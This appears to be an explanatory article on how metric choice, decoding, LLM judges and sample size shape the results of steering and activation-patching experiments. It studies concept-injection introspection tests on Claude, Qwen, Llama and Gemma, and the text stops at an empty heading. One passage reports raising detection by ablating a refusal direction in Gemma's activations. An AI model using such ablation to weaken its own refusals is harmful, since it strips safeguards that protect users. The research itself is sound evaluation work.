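# How the choice of evaluation metric can decide whether an intervention on a language model appears to work

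## From a changed activation to a verdict

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. To produce the next token from the prompt, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in one layer after another. Researchers often change these numbers, either to find out which part of the network causes an answer or to push the model towards a behaviour, such as honesty, without retraining it. An intervention is any deliberate change to the activations, the weights (the numbers set during training) or the prompt that a researcher makes to see how it affects the output.

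After changing an activation, a researcher can judge whether the output changed by counting sampled answers, reading off the probability of an answer, comparing the raw scores behind that probability, or having a second model grade the text. These measures can give opposite verdicts on the same experiment, because the effect of the changed activation goes through a series of conversions before it is reported as a number, and nearly all of them lose information.

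### How a model picks a token

For each position in the text, the network's last layer produces a vector, a list of numbers. To predict the next token, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Each comparison gives that token a raw score, called a logit, which is higher the better the two vectors line up. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) illustrate these steps in *The Token Not Taken* with a toy example of a customer-service agent that has four possible next tokens. The logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request, which softmax converts into probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%.

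A decoder then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so this agent would look up the order every time. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the agent would deny the request in about one run in fifty. The temperature setting rescales the logits before they are converted to probabilities. Halving the normal temperature lowers the chance of denial to 0.1%, and doubling it raises the chance to about 8%. The decoder adds the chosen token to the text, and the whole computation runs again for the next one.

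Chance enters only when a token is sampled. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the network computes the same logits every time if the weights, the text and the numerical conditions are fixed. Hosted services can vary the logits slightly, for instance through the way they batch requests. So a researcher who runs a prompt once with an intervention and once without, and compares the logits, has no sampling noise to average away on that prompt.

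### Steering and activation patching

Most work on activations uses one of two kinds of intervention. In steering, the researcher adds a steering vector to the activations to push the output towards a concept or behaviour. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) describe a common recipe, Contrastive Activation Addition, in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. The researcher runs the model on multiple-choice prompts with a desirable answer attached and again with an undesirable one, subtracts the second set of activations from the first, and averages the differences to get the steering vector. In their own tests, they doubled such vectors and added them at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta. The later layers process the changed activations, which changes the logits. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore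 measures the effect by computing the logits of the answer tokens with and without steering.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one layer's activations with the saved ones. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that layer carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for every layer shows which layers carry this information. The output of a patched run usually falls between the two unpatched outputs, so the researcher again needs a metric that can detect a partial change.

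### One effect followed down the chain

Suppose a model can answer a question only with "yes" or "no", and a steering vector raises the probability of "yes" from 1% to 3%. The effect is real, and the odds of "yes" have roughly tripled. The logit difference, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", equals the logarithm of those odds.

| Measure | Without steering | With steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
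| Logit difference, "yes" minus "no" | −4.60 | −3.48 | +1.12 |
| Probability of "yes" | 1% | 3% | +2 points |
| Greedy answer | no | no | none |
| "Yes" answers in ten samples, likeliest count | 0 | 0 | none |

The first row may already understate the effect, because networks sometimes compensate for damage. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on this "Hydra effect" in which backup components made up for about 70% of what a disabled component had contributed. The logits then reflect only the remaining 30% or so of its contribution. A logit difference also leaves out every token outside the pair it compares. The invented case has no other tokens, but a real model might begin its answer with "Well" or "I".

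Converting logits to probabilities discards only a constant added to every logit. But it changes the scale, so an effect that looks substantial in logits can appear as a change of just two percentage points in probability.

The main distortion comes from the decoder. Greedy decoding outputs only the most likely token, so in a yes/no case the answer doesn't become "yes" until the probability of "yes" passes 50%. A rise from 1% to 49% would look like no effect, while a rise from 49.9% to 50.1% would flip the answer. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) uses greedy decoding in all its steering experiments so that sampling variance isn't mistaken for an effect of the vector. This rules out one source of error but hides every shift that leaves the top token in place.

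Pres and colleagues give an example of such a hidden shift. They steered Llama 2 towards myopia, meaning a preference for quick rewards, and asked it to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. The model chose "the latter option", waiting, so a reader would have judged the steering a failure. Yet "latter" and "immediate" each had a next-token probability of 0.39, and "shorter" and "short" together had another 0.16, so a different random seed could have produced the opposite answer. None of those three short-term words was among the unsteered model's ten most likely tokens.

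The same problem occurs in unlearning, where developers train a model to lose specific knowledge. According to *Leak@$k$* (2025), most evaluations of unlearning still use greedy decoding, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) found that such evaluations falsely indicated success. Part of the reason is that each token affects the ones after it. In an example from *Leak@$k$*, greedy decoding never produces the first token of a sensitive answer, but sampling can, and the model then assigns much higher probability to the tokens that follow.

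Sampling can produce unlikely answers, but each draw records only the chosen token, not its probability. In the invented case, ten draws contain no "yes" 90% of the time without steering and 74% of the time with it. About two times in three, neither set of draws contains a "yes". At temperature 0.5 instead of 1, the probabilities of "yes" fall to about 0.01% without steering and 0.1% with it, and even a thousand draws from each would probably not reveal the difference.

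A bare "yes" needs no interpreting, but a paragraph does, and many studies hand that job to an LLM judge, a language model that labels or rates another model's answers. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), for instance, steers a model to complete a half-finished sentence so that it evokes a target word such as "bank", and has GPT-4o score the completions. The label discards the wording and adds the judge's mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a yes/no label. If θ is the true rate of the behaviour, the judge will report on average

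θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity),

where sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge catches and specificity the share of non-cases that it correctly passes over. Give the invented case a decent judge, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The true rates of 1% and 3% become judged rates of 5.9% and 7.6%. Most of the "yes" labels are now false alarms, and a tripling has turned into a rise of less than a third.

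Averaging labels into a rate discards which prompts changed. The verdict then reduces the rate to "works" or "doesn't work", usually based on a statistical test of whether chance could readily produce the difference. Even if the steered arm gets one "yes" in ten and the other arm gets none, the test won't rule out chance.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured a chain of this kind on real models. They were studying how test scores grow with the computing power used in training, but the conversions are much the same. For each question in a multiple-choice benchmark, they computed the correlation between score and computing power across the models of a family. On the ARC Challenge benchmark, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability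 of the right answer. The share fell to 40% when they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, and it fell further when they used accuracy, which marks each question right or wrong.

They attribute the loss of signal to the wrong options. A right answer with a probability of 0.4 ranks first if the other 0.6 is split evenly among three wrong options, but not if one wrong option has all of it. Much of the signal was therefore lost before any rounding, as soon as the score depended on the alternatives. A logit difference also depends on an alternative, which is one reason not to treat it as a clean measure of the answer being studied.

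### Resolution, floors and null results

Greedy decoding has poor resolution. The International Vocabulary of Metrology (JCGM, entry 4.14) defines resolution as the smallest change in the measured quantity that produces a perceptible change in the reading. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to language models, as the smallest difference in probability that an evaluation can detect. Metric resolution is therefore the smallest change in a model's output distribution that a metric can register. According to the vocabulary, resolution can depend on noise and on the value being measured, and both are true here. A rate estimated from ten samples is noisy and changes only in steps of ten points. To register a change, greedy decoding needs the probability of "yes" to rise by 49 points when it starts at 1%, and by almost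 nothing when it starts just under 50%.

Floor and ceiling effects are a related problem. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression with ceiling or floor data*, describe them in tests on people: the test is so hard or so easy that a substantial share of those taking it get the lowest or highest possible score, which hides the differences among them. Similarly, if a model answers "yes" zero times out of ten before an intervention, that count cannot fall, so it would not show the effect of a vector that reduced the probability of "yes" from 1% to 0.1%. At the other end, if a model already shows a behaviour in 99% of its answers, a vector meant to strengthen that behaviour can raise the rate by at most one percentage point.

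If the count stays at zero in both arms, the researcher has a null result, a finding of no detected effect. In many fields the usual criterion is a p-value above 0.05, meaning that a difference at least as large would turn up more than one time in twenty if the intervention did nothing. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, stress that this can happen when an effect is present: even a study large enough to detect the assumed effect 80% of the time will miss it in the other 20%. A miss of this kind is a false negative. The opposite error, a false positive, is a verdict that an intervention worked when it did nothing. The ten-sample experiment above is very likely to end in a false negative, and its null result is close to worthless as evidence that the vector has no effect. (How many samples would do is a matter of arithmetic, and for small probabilities the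 number is large.)

### Two different questions

Whether 1% to 3% counts as an effect depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the question is whether the intervention affects the model's computation at all, a threshold only obscures the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploratory work, especially the logit difference. They argue that many components each contribute a little to an answer, and that accuracy can make a significant contributor look irrelevant because that component alone did not change the answer.

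One may also ask whether the intervention changes the text users read, rather than just the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda accept that when the aim is to confirm a finding, accuracy is in some sense "the metric we care about". Hu and colleagues go further, objecting that a smooth substitute gives evaluators too little information about the pass-or-fail result they want. They kept the pass-or-fail metric but measured it more precisely, sampling answers to each problem until one or two passed, up to about 100,000 tries. Small models that scored zero by the usual method succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the rate rose steadily with model size.

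*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses the logits to compute the probability that a model will reproduce a given passage, which takes less compute than generating the text. This method works when the target is a fixed string or a "yes". Hu and colleagues explain that it generally fails for open tasks, because there are too many possible correct answers to list.

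The answer to the question about users also depends on how many of them there are. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from the fact that developers test on sets many orders of magnitude smaller than deployment, so behaviours absent from the test can still appear in use. If a service using the invented model received the same question a million times, the steering vector would add about 20,000 "yes" answers with ordinary sampling and none with greedy decoding.

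## Concept injection: a model that says no while its probability of yes rises

Published research on concept injection contains a close counterpart to the invented case, in which the probability of "yes" rises from 1% to 3% while sampled answers stay at "no". In concept injection, a researcher adds a concept's steering vector to a model's activations and then asks the model whether it notices anything. The method is meant to test for introspection, defined narrowly as a report about an internal state that is accurate and depends on that state. Tests on Claude, Qwen, Llama and Gemma models have produced results ranging from a 20% success rate to no successes in 400 trials. Differences between the models explain some of this variation, but much of it comes from the choice of measure.

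### Claude: about one success in five

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced the test on Anthropic's Claude models. To make a steering vector for each of 50 random words, he recorded the activations after the prompt "Tell me about" plus the word, then subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He injected the vector from just before the question until the end of the reply.

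Lindsey sampled the replies at temperature 1 and had an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, grade them. A reply was a success only if it met four conditions:

- it answers the question affirmatively;
- it names the injected concept correctly;
- it reports the detection before it mentions the concept;
- it is coherent, without garbled text or hallucinations.

The condition about order excludes replies in which the model could have worked out the answer from its own odd wording. At the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, no production model claimed to detect one.

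The 20% figure is the best result from a sweep over layers and strengths, so most settings give less. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) describes a "sweet spot" in strength, below which the model doesn't detect the injection and above which the injection produces hallucinations or incoherent text.

Many of the failures still showed traces of the injection. With the vector for "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Another reply failed only because of the order of events. It first denied any injection, then used the word "amphitheaters" for no reason, remarked that this was odd and reported the injection correctly.

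Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 a more general question, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the setup. Injection raised the share of affirmative replies from 20% to 42% in 50 trials, but only two of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. Counting affirmative replies therefore gives a rise of 22 percentage points, while requiring awareness of the concept gives a success rate of 4%. Lindsey accepts that a model could introspect without showing it in its replies, and he limits his claims to introspection that the model puts into words.

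### Qwen: reading the probability instead of the answer

An effect can also be present in the probabilities and absent from the reply, as vgel, in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, found with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba. (The name belongs to Theia Pearson-Vogel, who later led a fuller study of the same model.) The experiment relies on the cache that a language model builds as it reads. For each token, the network stores intermediate results at every layer, and later tokens draw on these instead of recomputing them. The procedure has five steps:

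1. Make a steering vector by contrasting activations for "Please talk about cat" with activations for "Please talk about anything".
2. Add the vector at strength 20 to layers 21 to 42, of 64, while the model reads the first message and a fixed reply consisting of an empty pair of brackets.
3. Remove the vector. The cached results for the first turn still carry its traces.
4. Add a second message asking whether the model detects an injected thought, and begin the reply with "The answer is".
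5. Read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, and compare them with a run that had no injection.

The text is identical in both runs, and the injection ends before the question. The model therefore can't infer the injection from its own wording, which it might do in Lindsey's design if the judge ignored the order of events. Any difference in the probabilities must come from the cache.

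After a "cat" injection, the model's sampled answer was that there had been no injected thought. The probabilities had moved all the same:

| Injected concept | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Logit difference, "yes" minus "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150% | 100% | −6.50 |
| "Bread" | 0.193% | 99.609% | −6.25 |
| "Cat" | 0.522% | 99.609% | −5.25 |

The last column is calculated from the "yes" probabilities, assuming that "no" has all the remaining probability. The "cat" vector multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 3.5, slightly more than in the invented case. But the model would answer "yes" only about once in 190 samples, so a researcher who drew ten or twenty would very likely see only denials. The control questions suggest that the shift isn't just a general drift towards "yes".

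The effect was much larger when the prompt also included the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a passage on how a transformer, the type of network behind these models, could access its own earlier states. With this prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.757% without an injection, 53.1% with the "cat" injection and 20.2% with the "bread" injection. Greedy decoding would therefore have produced "yes" for "cat" but not for "bread", although both injections caused large shifts in logits (about 5.0 and 3.5). For "cat", the added text made the effect 140 times larger in percentage points but only four times larger in logits.

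### The finer measure has a resolution too

Oddly, the table's "no" column falls by the same 0.391 points for both concepts, although "yes" rises by 0.372 points for "cat" and only 0.043 for "bread". The row without an injection also adds up to more than 100%.

Rounding probably explains both, though this is an inference from the published figures and not a finding of vgel's. Many researchers run language models in bfloat16, a number format with eight binary digits of precision, and the follow-up study loaded this same model in it. Between 50% and 100%, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/256, about 0.39 points apart, so the closest value below 100% is 255/256, or 99.609%. A true value of about 99.85% without an injection would round up to 100%. With "bread" injected, the true value would be about 99.8%, almost exactly halfway between 99.609% and 100%, and it evidently rounded down.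 The reported fall for "bread" would then be about nine times the real one.

The "yes" column doesn't have this problem because the format has much finer steps near zero, but the logits behind it may. All the logit differences in the table are multiples of one eighth, and so are those implied by the post's other results for single vectors. One eighth is the spacing of bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32, a plausible range for the logits of a model's top tokens. If that is the cause, "bread" moved the logit difference by only two steps, and rounding in the four logits involved ("yes" and "no", with and without the injection) could add up to an error of two steps, so the true shift could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.5. The "cat" shift is ten steps, much larger than this error.

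With the plain prompt, then, the shift from a single "bread" vector is close to the smallest that this measure can register.

### From two vectors to ninety

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, repeated the experiment with nine concepts, including cats, bread, love, death and programming. They trained ten vectors for each concept from different random seeds and tested them with 24 prompts, which combined four ways of describing the injection with five background documents or none. With an accurate description of the injection, the mean probabilities of "yes" were:

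| Background document | Without injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| On how a model could introspect | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The abstract highlights a rise from 0.3% to 39.9%. Both figures come from runs with an injection, so the rise measures the effect of adding the document. The injection itself raises the probability of "yes" by about 0.1 percentage points without the document and by 39.1 points with it.

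With an injection, these averages differ from the figures in the blog post, which came from one vector per concept, because the readings depend on the vector and vectors vary with the concept and the seed. With the document, the blog's "cat" vector reached 53.1% and its "bread" vector 20.2%, and the mean over ninety vectors lies between them. The readings without an injection agree, since 0.150% and 0.757% round to the blog's 0.2% and 0.8%. The mean for an arbitrary concept is probably lower than the mean reported here. In a post on the paper's first version, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues explain that they chose the nine concepts from a longer list, partly for how well the model detected them.

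The choice of prompt mattered as much as the choice of vector. The team scored each prompt by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so 50% is chance. The prompt with the accurate description and no document scored 50.1%. The best prompt scored 84%. It asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and included a page of filler Latin. With the accurate description and a poetic document, the probability of "yes" was 47% without an injection and lower with one.

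Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens to estimate roughly what the model would answer if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The method converts that layer's activations into token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. Although the injection ended at layer 42, it had no visible effect on the probability of "yes" until about layer 48. The gap between runs with and without an injection was widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% with an injection. The gap then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three untested explanations for the model's tendency to deny injections: it may come from training on human feedback, from the pretraining text, or from the strangeness of the question.

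In the earlier experiment, vgel saw the logit lens probability of "yes" rise in the late layers even without an injection, though less than with one, and warned that the method can mislead. A high probability of "yes" at layer 60 therefore proves little by itself, and the evidence is the difference between the two runs.

### The same prompt in other models

The team repeated the tests on two larger models with three seeds each. These are the balanced accuracies with the accurate description:

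| Model | No document | Document on introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama, Meta's model, showed the opposite pattern from the two Qwen models. With no document, injection raised its probability of "yes" by 50.5 points, an effect large enough to see in a few dozen sampled answers. With the document, the probability of "yes" was 97% even without an injection. The accuracy of 37.9% implies that injection lowered that probability to about 73%.

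A ceiling effect would explain why the probability didn't rise, but not why it fell by about 24 points. A researcher who had tuned the prompt on Qwen and then used it on Llama would have concluded that Llama couldn't detect injections, when in fact the plain prompt worked better on Llama.

### None in 400

An independent researcher applied Lindsey's four conditions to Llama-3.1-405B, the largest openly available Llama, and found no successes in 400 trials with an injection and no false positives in 80 trials without one. The researcher tested two of Lindsey's concepts, "love" and "all caps", at five strengths, with 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and prompt version. The concepts were injected at layer 84 of 126, about as deep as the best layer in Claude, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies. Further runs at layers 70, 90 and 100 and at finer steps of strength gave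 the same result.

No injection strength produced a coherent reply that named the concept. At low strengths the replies were coherent but never mentioned the concept, and at high strengths the model named it only in babble, such as long strings of the word "caps". The researcher tentatively concluded that success on Lindsey's conditions depends on how Anthropic trains its largest models, and that the result refutes the idea that introspection is a general property of large trained models.

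The researcher also gave reasons to doubt this. Because of cost, the researcher used weights compressed to eight bits, which could disturb the activations. The injection code differed from Anthropic's, and two concepts might happen to be hard for Llama. Others had found shifts in probability in open models, but these didn't contradict the null result because they weren't comparable with a count of strict successes.

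### The same Llama with 821 concepts

The choice of layer may matter more than any of these. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same Llama model and Qwen3-235B with 821 concepts, and varied the injection layer in Llama from 20 to 90. The share of Llama's coherent replies that reported an injection was 31.7% at layer 30 but only 4.3% at layer 70. The share that named the right concept was 12.9% at layer 30 and 0.7% at layer 80. Neither model produced a false detection in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

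The depth that worked best in Claude was therefore close to the worst in Llama. If strict successes at layer 84 were as common as correct answers at layer 80, 400 trials would yield fewer than three, and counting incoherent replies as failures would lower that number further. Zero successes at layer 84 are weak evidence about layer 30, which the replication didn't test.

The percentages aren't directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%. Lederman and Mahowald exclude incoherent replies from the total, whereas Lindsey counts them as failures, and they average over several strengths instead of taking the best. They also found that at many layers the models said "yes" about as often when asked about another model as when asked about themselves, so a "yes" doesn't always mean that the model detected the injection.

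Their study also explains why requiring a model to name the concept lowers the count so much. Of 4,733 replies in which Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, about three quarters named "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald take this as evidence that the models detect that something is unusual without access to what it is. On that view, a strict score requires both detecting an injection, which these models can do, and identifying the concept, which they mostly cannot.

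They then applied the logit lens to coherent replies in which the model denied any injection. In the middle layers of both models, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell in the late layers. So the Llama model that scored zero in 400 trials responds internally to injections it denies.

### What holds the answer at "no"

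Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced part of the cause in Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. They tested 500 concepts. In sampled responses at a moderate injection strength, the model claimed to detect a concept 10.8% of the time and both claimed a detection and named the concept 4.6% of the time, with no false positives.

To find what produces the denials, Macar and colleagues searched for components that lower the logit difference between "yes" and "no". They found "gate" features, which are most active when there is no injection and push the answer towards "no". An injection activates many other features in earlier layers, which make the gates less active. When the researchers left the injection in place but reset the main gates to their normal activity, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1% (at a higher strength than before),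 so the gates account for much of the effect.

One of their examples shows a floor effect. The model never reported an injection of "Monuments", so its sampled detection rate was 0%. Yet the features that this injection activated still reduced the main gate's activity, which rose when the researchers disabled those features. The injection had acted on the mechanism that produces the answer, but not strongly enough to change what the model said.

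Macar and colleagues also raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% by removing a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests. The rate of both detecting a concept and naming it correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, and false positives rose to 7.3%. A small trained vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, with no false positives. The same layers remained important after training, which Macar and colleagues take as a sign that the vector amplified an existing skill rather than adding a new one.

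### Where the results conflict

The null result on Llama-3.1-405B doesn't contradict any of these measurements, because nobody else applied the four conditions to that model at those layers. The proposed explanation for it is harder to defend, because Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma all detected injections and named the right concept in some sampled replies without Anthropic's training. The studies of those models used looser grading than Lindsey's, so Claude may still be unusual in how often it meets the full standard.

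The papers conflict more directly over prompts. Macar and colleagues call detection somewhat robust to changes of wording in Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, whereas Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that it depended heavily on wording in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Because the models differ, both may be right. The contrast is also one of degree, since a prompt that demanded a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma too. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also report that another group failed to reproduce the effect in Qwen2.5-72B. In their own tests, that model's accuracy was 55% without a document and between 79% and 94% with one, so a different prompt could explain the failure.

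The rise in "yes" is consistent with the sampled denials because both come from the same distribution, in which "yes" can become more likely and still be less likely than "no". The dispute is about what the rise means. Lederman and Mahowald argue that recovering the concept from the intermediate layers shows only that the injection persists there, not that the model has recognised it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They claim that the model's answers carry information about whether a concept was injected and which one, but leave open whether the model monitors its own states in any stronger sense.

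## How many samples a count needs

In vgel's experiment, the "cat" injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.150% to 0.522%, a shift that vgel calls difficult to notice with typical sampling. Step size and chance both limit how small a shift a count can detect, and for rare answers chance is by far the larger limit.

### The noise in one rate

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability p, and a researcher draws n independent answers. The share of "yes" answers will miss p by a random amount, whose typical size is the standard error:

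√[p(1 − p) / n]

Here p(1 − p) is the variance of a single yes/no answer, which is largest when p is 50%. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error next to every score. The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Intervals computed this way contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments.

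For the "cat" injection, 100 samples give a standard error of 0.72 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.522% rate of "yes" answers. The chance that none of the 100 answers is "yes" is (1 − 0.00522)¹⁰⁰, or about 59%. Without an injection, it is 86%. So about half of such experiments would find no "yes" answers either with or without the injection.

### Comparing two rates

To compare an arm without the intervention (true rate p₁) and an arm with it (true rate p₂), a researcher needs roughly this many samples in each:

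n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where the two numbers come from the two error rates. In a test at the 5% level, a difference is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of experiments to reach significance, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The terms in square brackets are the variances of a single answer from each arm. Because the difference is squared, an effect half as large needs about four times as many samples.

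| Comparison | Without | With | Samples per arm | Expected "yes" answers, both arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat", prompt with the added text on introspection | 0.757% | 53.1% | 8 | 4 |
| The invented case | 1% | 3% | 770 | 31 |
| "Cat", plain prompt | 0.150% | 0.522% | 3,800 | 26 |
| "Bread", plain prompt | 0.150% | 0.193% | 145,000 | 500 |

The other columns follow from the last one, because when "yes" is rare, precision depends almost entirely on the number of "yes" answers. Detecting a threefold rise takes 25 to 30 "yes" answers in total, however rare they are, so if both probabilities were ten times smaller, the experiment would need ten times as many samples. The "bread" injection raised the rate by less than a third, and detecting a rise of that size takes about 500 "yes" answers. Rounding may account for part of the "bread" shift, in which case even 145,000 samples are too few.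 Reading the next-token probability instead takes one pass through the network per arm.

Turned round, the formula gives the minimum detectable effect for a fixed number of samples:

p₂ − p₁ = 2.80 × √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

As p₂ appears on both sides, one solves for it by trial or as a quadratic equation. From a starting rate of 0.150%, an experiment with 80% power can detect a rise to these rates:

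| Samples per arm | Smallest detectable rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 28% |
| 100 | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.35% |

With 100 samples, the minimum detectable effect is about 7.5 percentage points, which is a better guide to the count's sensitivity than its step size of one point.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) advises researchers to choose the smallest effect that would matter before running anything, and to estimate the variance from a pilot. Computing statistical power afterwards from the observed difference is circular, because a small observed difference always produces low power.

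It is also easy to use the wrong version of the formula. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested whether AI agents leak private information, using 117 scenarios per agent, and reported a minimum detectable difference of 11.7 points. Their figures match the formula for comparing one sample with a rate already known exactly. When both rates come from samples, the variance doubles, and the same calculation gives about 16 points. Because every agent faced the same scenarios, the correct figure would be lower than this, by an amount that depends on how similarly the agents behaved. The differences Goel and Gurevych emphasise are 25 points or more, so their main findings aren't in doubt, but a reader who used the 11.7 figure to interpret a null result would rule out differences that the study could have missed.

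### Exact tests for small counts

These formulas assume that the observed rate follows a bell curve, which is a poor fit when an arm yields only a handful of "yes" answers. Fisher's exact test avoids this assumption. It takes the total number of "yes" answers as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them between the arms at least as unevenly as observed. With 100 samples per arm and no "yes" answers in the control arm, five in the other arm give a p-value of 0.059 and six give 0.029, so six are needed to get below 0.05. If the true rate in that other arm were 0.522%, six or more would occur in less than one in 10,000 experiments.

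To plan an experiment around Fisher's test, the researcher lists every pair of counts that would be significant and adds up their probabilities under the assumed rates. Fisher's test is stricter than the approximation, so the plain "cat" comparison needs roughly 4,300 samples per arm instead of 3,800, and the comparison with the added text needs about 12 instead of 8.

### What a count of zero rules out

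A count of zero still puts a ceiling on the true rate. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which n misses in a row would have a probability of exactly 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For the replication on Llama-3.1-405B, which had no successes in 400 trials, this gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the average success rate over all the conditions tested. The bound holds even if some conditions had higher success rates than others, because for a given average, uneven rates make 400 straight failures less likely.

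But Lindsey's 20% for Claude was the rate at the best setting, so a fair comparison needs Llama's best setting too. The 400 trials were split evenly across 20 combinations of settings, with 20 trials in each. For any one combination, the upper bound is 14%. If Llama had succeeded 5% of the time in one combination and never in the rest, it would still have scored 0 out of 20 in that combination about 36% of the time. Its average rate would have been 0.25%, which is within the 0.75% bound. A 20% rate in one combination would give 0 out of 20 only about 1% of the time. So the trials do exclude a success rate like Claude's in any particular combination they covered, but they don't exclude a lower rate such as 5%.

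The same applies to false-alarm rates. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which builds its test on Lindsey's, cites his 100 control trials without a false positive. Those trials put an upper bound of 3% on the false-alarm rate. Lederman and Mahowald's 50 control trials on Llama give a bound of 5.8%. Llama's detection rate of 31.7% at layer 30 is far above any plausible false-alarm rate, but its detection rate at layer 70 is 4.3%, and 50 control trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate that high.

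In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma failed to detect 63 of the 500 concepts in any of 100 trials. A concept with a true detection rate of 1% would have a 37% chance of going undetected in all 100, so the 63 may well include concepts that the model occasionally detects.

### Variation that remains when the sampling noise is gone

Miller divides the variance of an average score into two parts. Each question has its own expected score, and these differ between questions. On top of that, a sampled answer varies around the expected score for its question. With n questions and one answer to each,

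variance of the average = (variance between questions + average sampling variance) / n

Directly reading the answer's probability removes the second part completely. The first part remains, and in an injection experiment it covers differences between prompts, concepts and the random seeds used to generate the steering vectors.

Detection rates can vary widely between concepts. Gemma never detected 63 concepts but detected 55 others in at least 90% of trials. The 50,000 trials come in 500 groups, one per concept. If the concepts' rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard error for an average over concepts in general is about 1.3 points. Treating all the trials as independent would give a standard error of at most 0.22 points, about a sixth as large.

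Statisticians call such groups clusters. A clustered standard error adds a term to the ordinary variance for every pair of answers in the same cluster. The term is positive when both answers fall on the same side of the overall average. If all the answers in a cluster agree, the cluster counts as a single observation. Miller calculated both clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text. It was nearly twice as large on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages, and 10% larger on the reading test RACE-H.

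The measurements by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues have no sampling noise, but they cover only nine concepts. If the nine have a standard deviation of 20 points, roughly what the gap between "cat" (53.1%) and "bread" (20.2%) suggests, the standard error of their mean is 20/√9, or 6.7 points. The 95% interval then extends about 15 points either side of the mean, a little more than 1.96 standard errors because nine values give only a rough estimate of the spread. Training more vectors per concept would estimate each concept's own average more precisely but would hardly narrow this interval. It also wouldn't correct for the team's preference for concepts that the model detected well. Jarmak warns that more runs can narrow the uncertainty around the wrong population.

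### More questions or more answers

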